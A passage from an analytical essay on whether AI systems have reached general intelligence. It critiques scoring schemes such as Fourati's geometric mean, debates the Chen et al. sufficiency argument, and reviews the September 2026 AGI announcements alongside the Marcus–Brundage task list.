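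The score also depends heavily on how researchers divide up the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged memory storage and retrieval, as McGrew's list does, GPT-5 would have scored 20 percent on the combined component instead of 0 percent on storage and 40 percent on retrieval. Its coherence-adjusted score would have been about 55 percent instead of 24 percent. Small measurement differences also have a large effect. Scoring 1 percent on storage instead of 0 would raise the coherence-adjusted score from 24 to about 36 percent.

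Fourati notes that the score for a single ability can itself hide weaknesses. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 percent under a weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero on the card-sorting test. Fourati concludes that GPT-5's general competence is at most 24 percent. It is equally reasonable to conclude that a mean this strict can make almost any system look incompetent if researchers divide its abilities finely enough.

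As further support, Fourati points out that 24 percent is close to the 18 percent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but that score would not raise a zero for memory storage.

Even Fourati rejects using the lowest score alone, because it would show no progress until that one ability improved. Treating the weakest ability as decisive makes most sense when judging whether an agent can do a particular job. An assistant with no memory across sessions is unfit to book travel over several weeks, but it can still answer isolated questions about visa rules.

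### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that current language models meet it. They think that no single test settles the question and that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.

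Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it. They conclude that leading models meet the first two. None of the three levels specifically requires memory across sessions.

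Another objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but if both then took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to become good at it sooner. Learning speed therefore matters much more if general intelligence means the ability to acquire skills, as it does in the argument for sufficiency, than if it means having them.

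AI researchers disagree on this point too. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and should learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Elisa Freschi, in another comment on the Daily Nous article, thinks the gap in data between children and language models is so large that they must learn in different ways.

A second objection is that models confidently make false statements. Chen and his co-authors reply that this is becoming rarer and that people also have false memories, which they often assert confidently. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a model's recall is unreliable, but not to the complaint that a model forgets a conversation entirely when the session ends. David Duffy, also commenting at Daily Nous, compares that forgetting to Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and doubts that such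 a deficit rules out general intelligence. His comparison has the same problem as H.M.'s case, since people with the syndrome had decades of normal memory first.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that we infer intelligence from another person's answers partly because we know a human brain produced them, so knowing how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence and not a bias. Someone who saw only the rota program's excellent rotas, for example, might think it understood the nurses, but would change their mind after reading the code.

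Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related objection with an experiment on judging news sources. Language models often gave the same final ratings as people, but they tended to give confident verdicts when there was little evidence and people withheld judgement. They also argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmark scores are not sufficient evidence of this. They cite as economic evidence Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, though slow adoption could keep the figure low even if the technology were very capable.

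They played down AI's results in mathematics as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes applied to obscure problems. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This weakens their account of what models can do, but not their point that success on a set of tests does not establish generality.

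### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets this as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era has begun, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test. Brockman's interview with Stratechery, recorded before the launch, supports that reading, since he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The AGI Society also quotes him as saying "I do think we're there", but those words are not in the transcript it links to.

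Brockman expects AGI to be able to learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He called it a detail whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad, and said that scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far". His view is close to Reece's in the dispute over whether notes count as learning. A fairly narrow assistant could meet Brockman's description, so he must be taking breadth for granted.

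Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang's post credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang clearly had one, but that does not make his claim wrong. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

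The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6 percent on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6 percent on using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. None of these mainly tests memory across sessions. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a creation that the machine's designers cannot explain, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, a stronger model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

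Among the older proposals, the Robot Student Test comes closest to requiring the three abilities across many domains. The machine has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. In several subjects, it would need to remember first-year material in its third year, fit its courses around prerequisites and deadlines, and improve after poor marks. Even passing would not show that it could do everything a graduate can, such as looking after a child.

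Marcus replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports, and referred to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had set out in a bet in 2024. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks, in brief, are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and the characters' motives
- do the same with a new novel
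- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs written in prose into a form that a computer can check
- write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays that could win an Oscar
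- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Forrester objects that several of these describe superintelligence. The last three are certainly beyond almost everyone. The pass mark is eight, so a system that did the other seven perfectly would still need one of those three, and nearly every human would fail. Passing is therefore a poor necessary condition for human-level intelligence, but it could still be a good sufficient one.

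The tasks on the list don't test the three abilities equally. Learning a new game requires adapting to feedback, and writing a long program requires satisfying many constraints at once. No task explicitly requires the system to remember anything from an earlier session, although writing a book might in practice. Marcus, who proposed the test with Brundage, also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a system without memory storage can't be AGI. An agent could therefore pass the test without meeting the definition.
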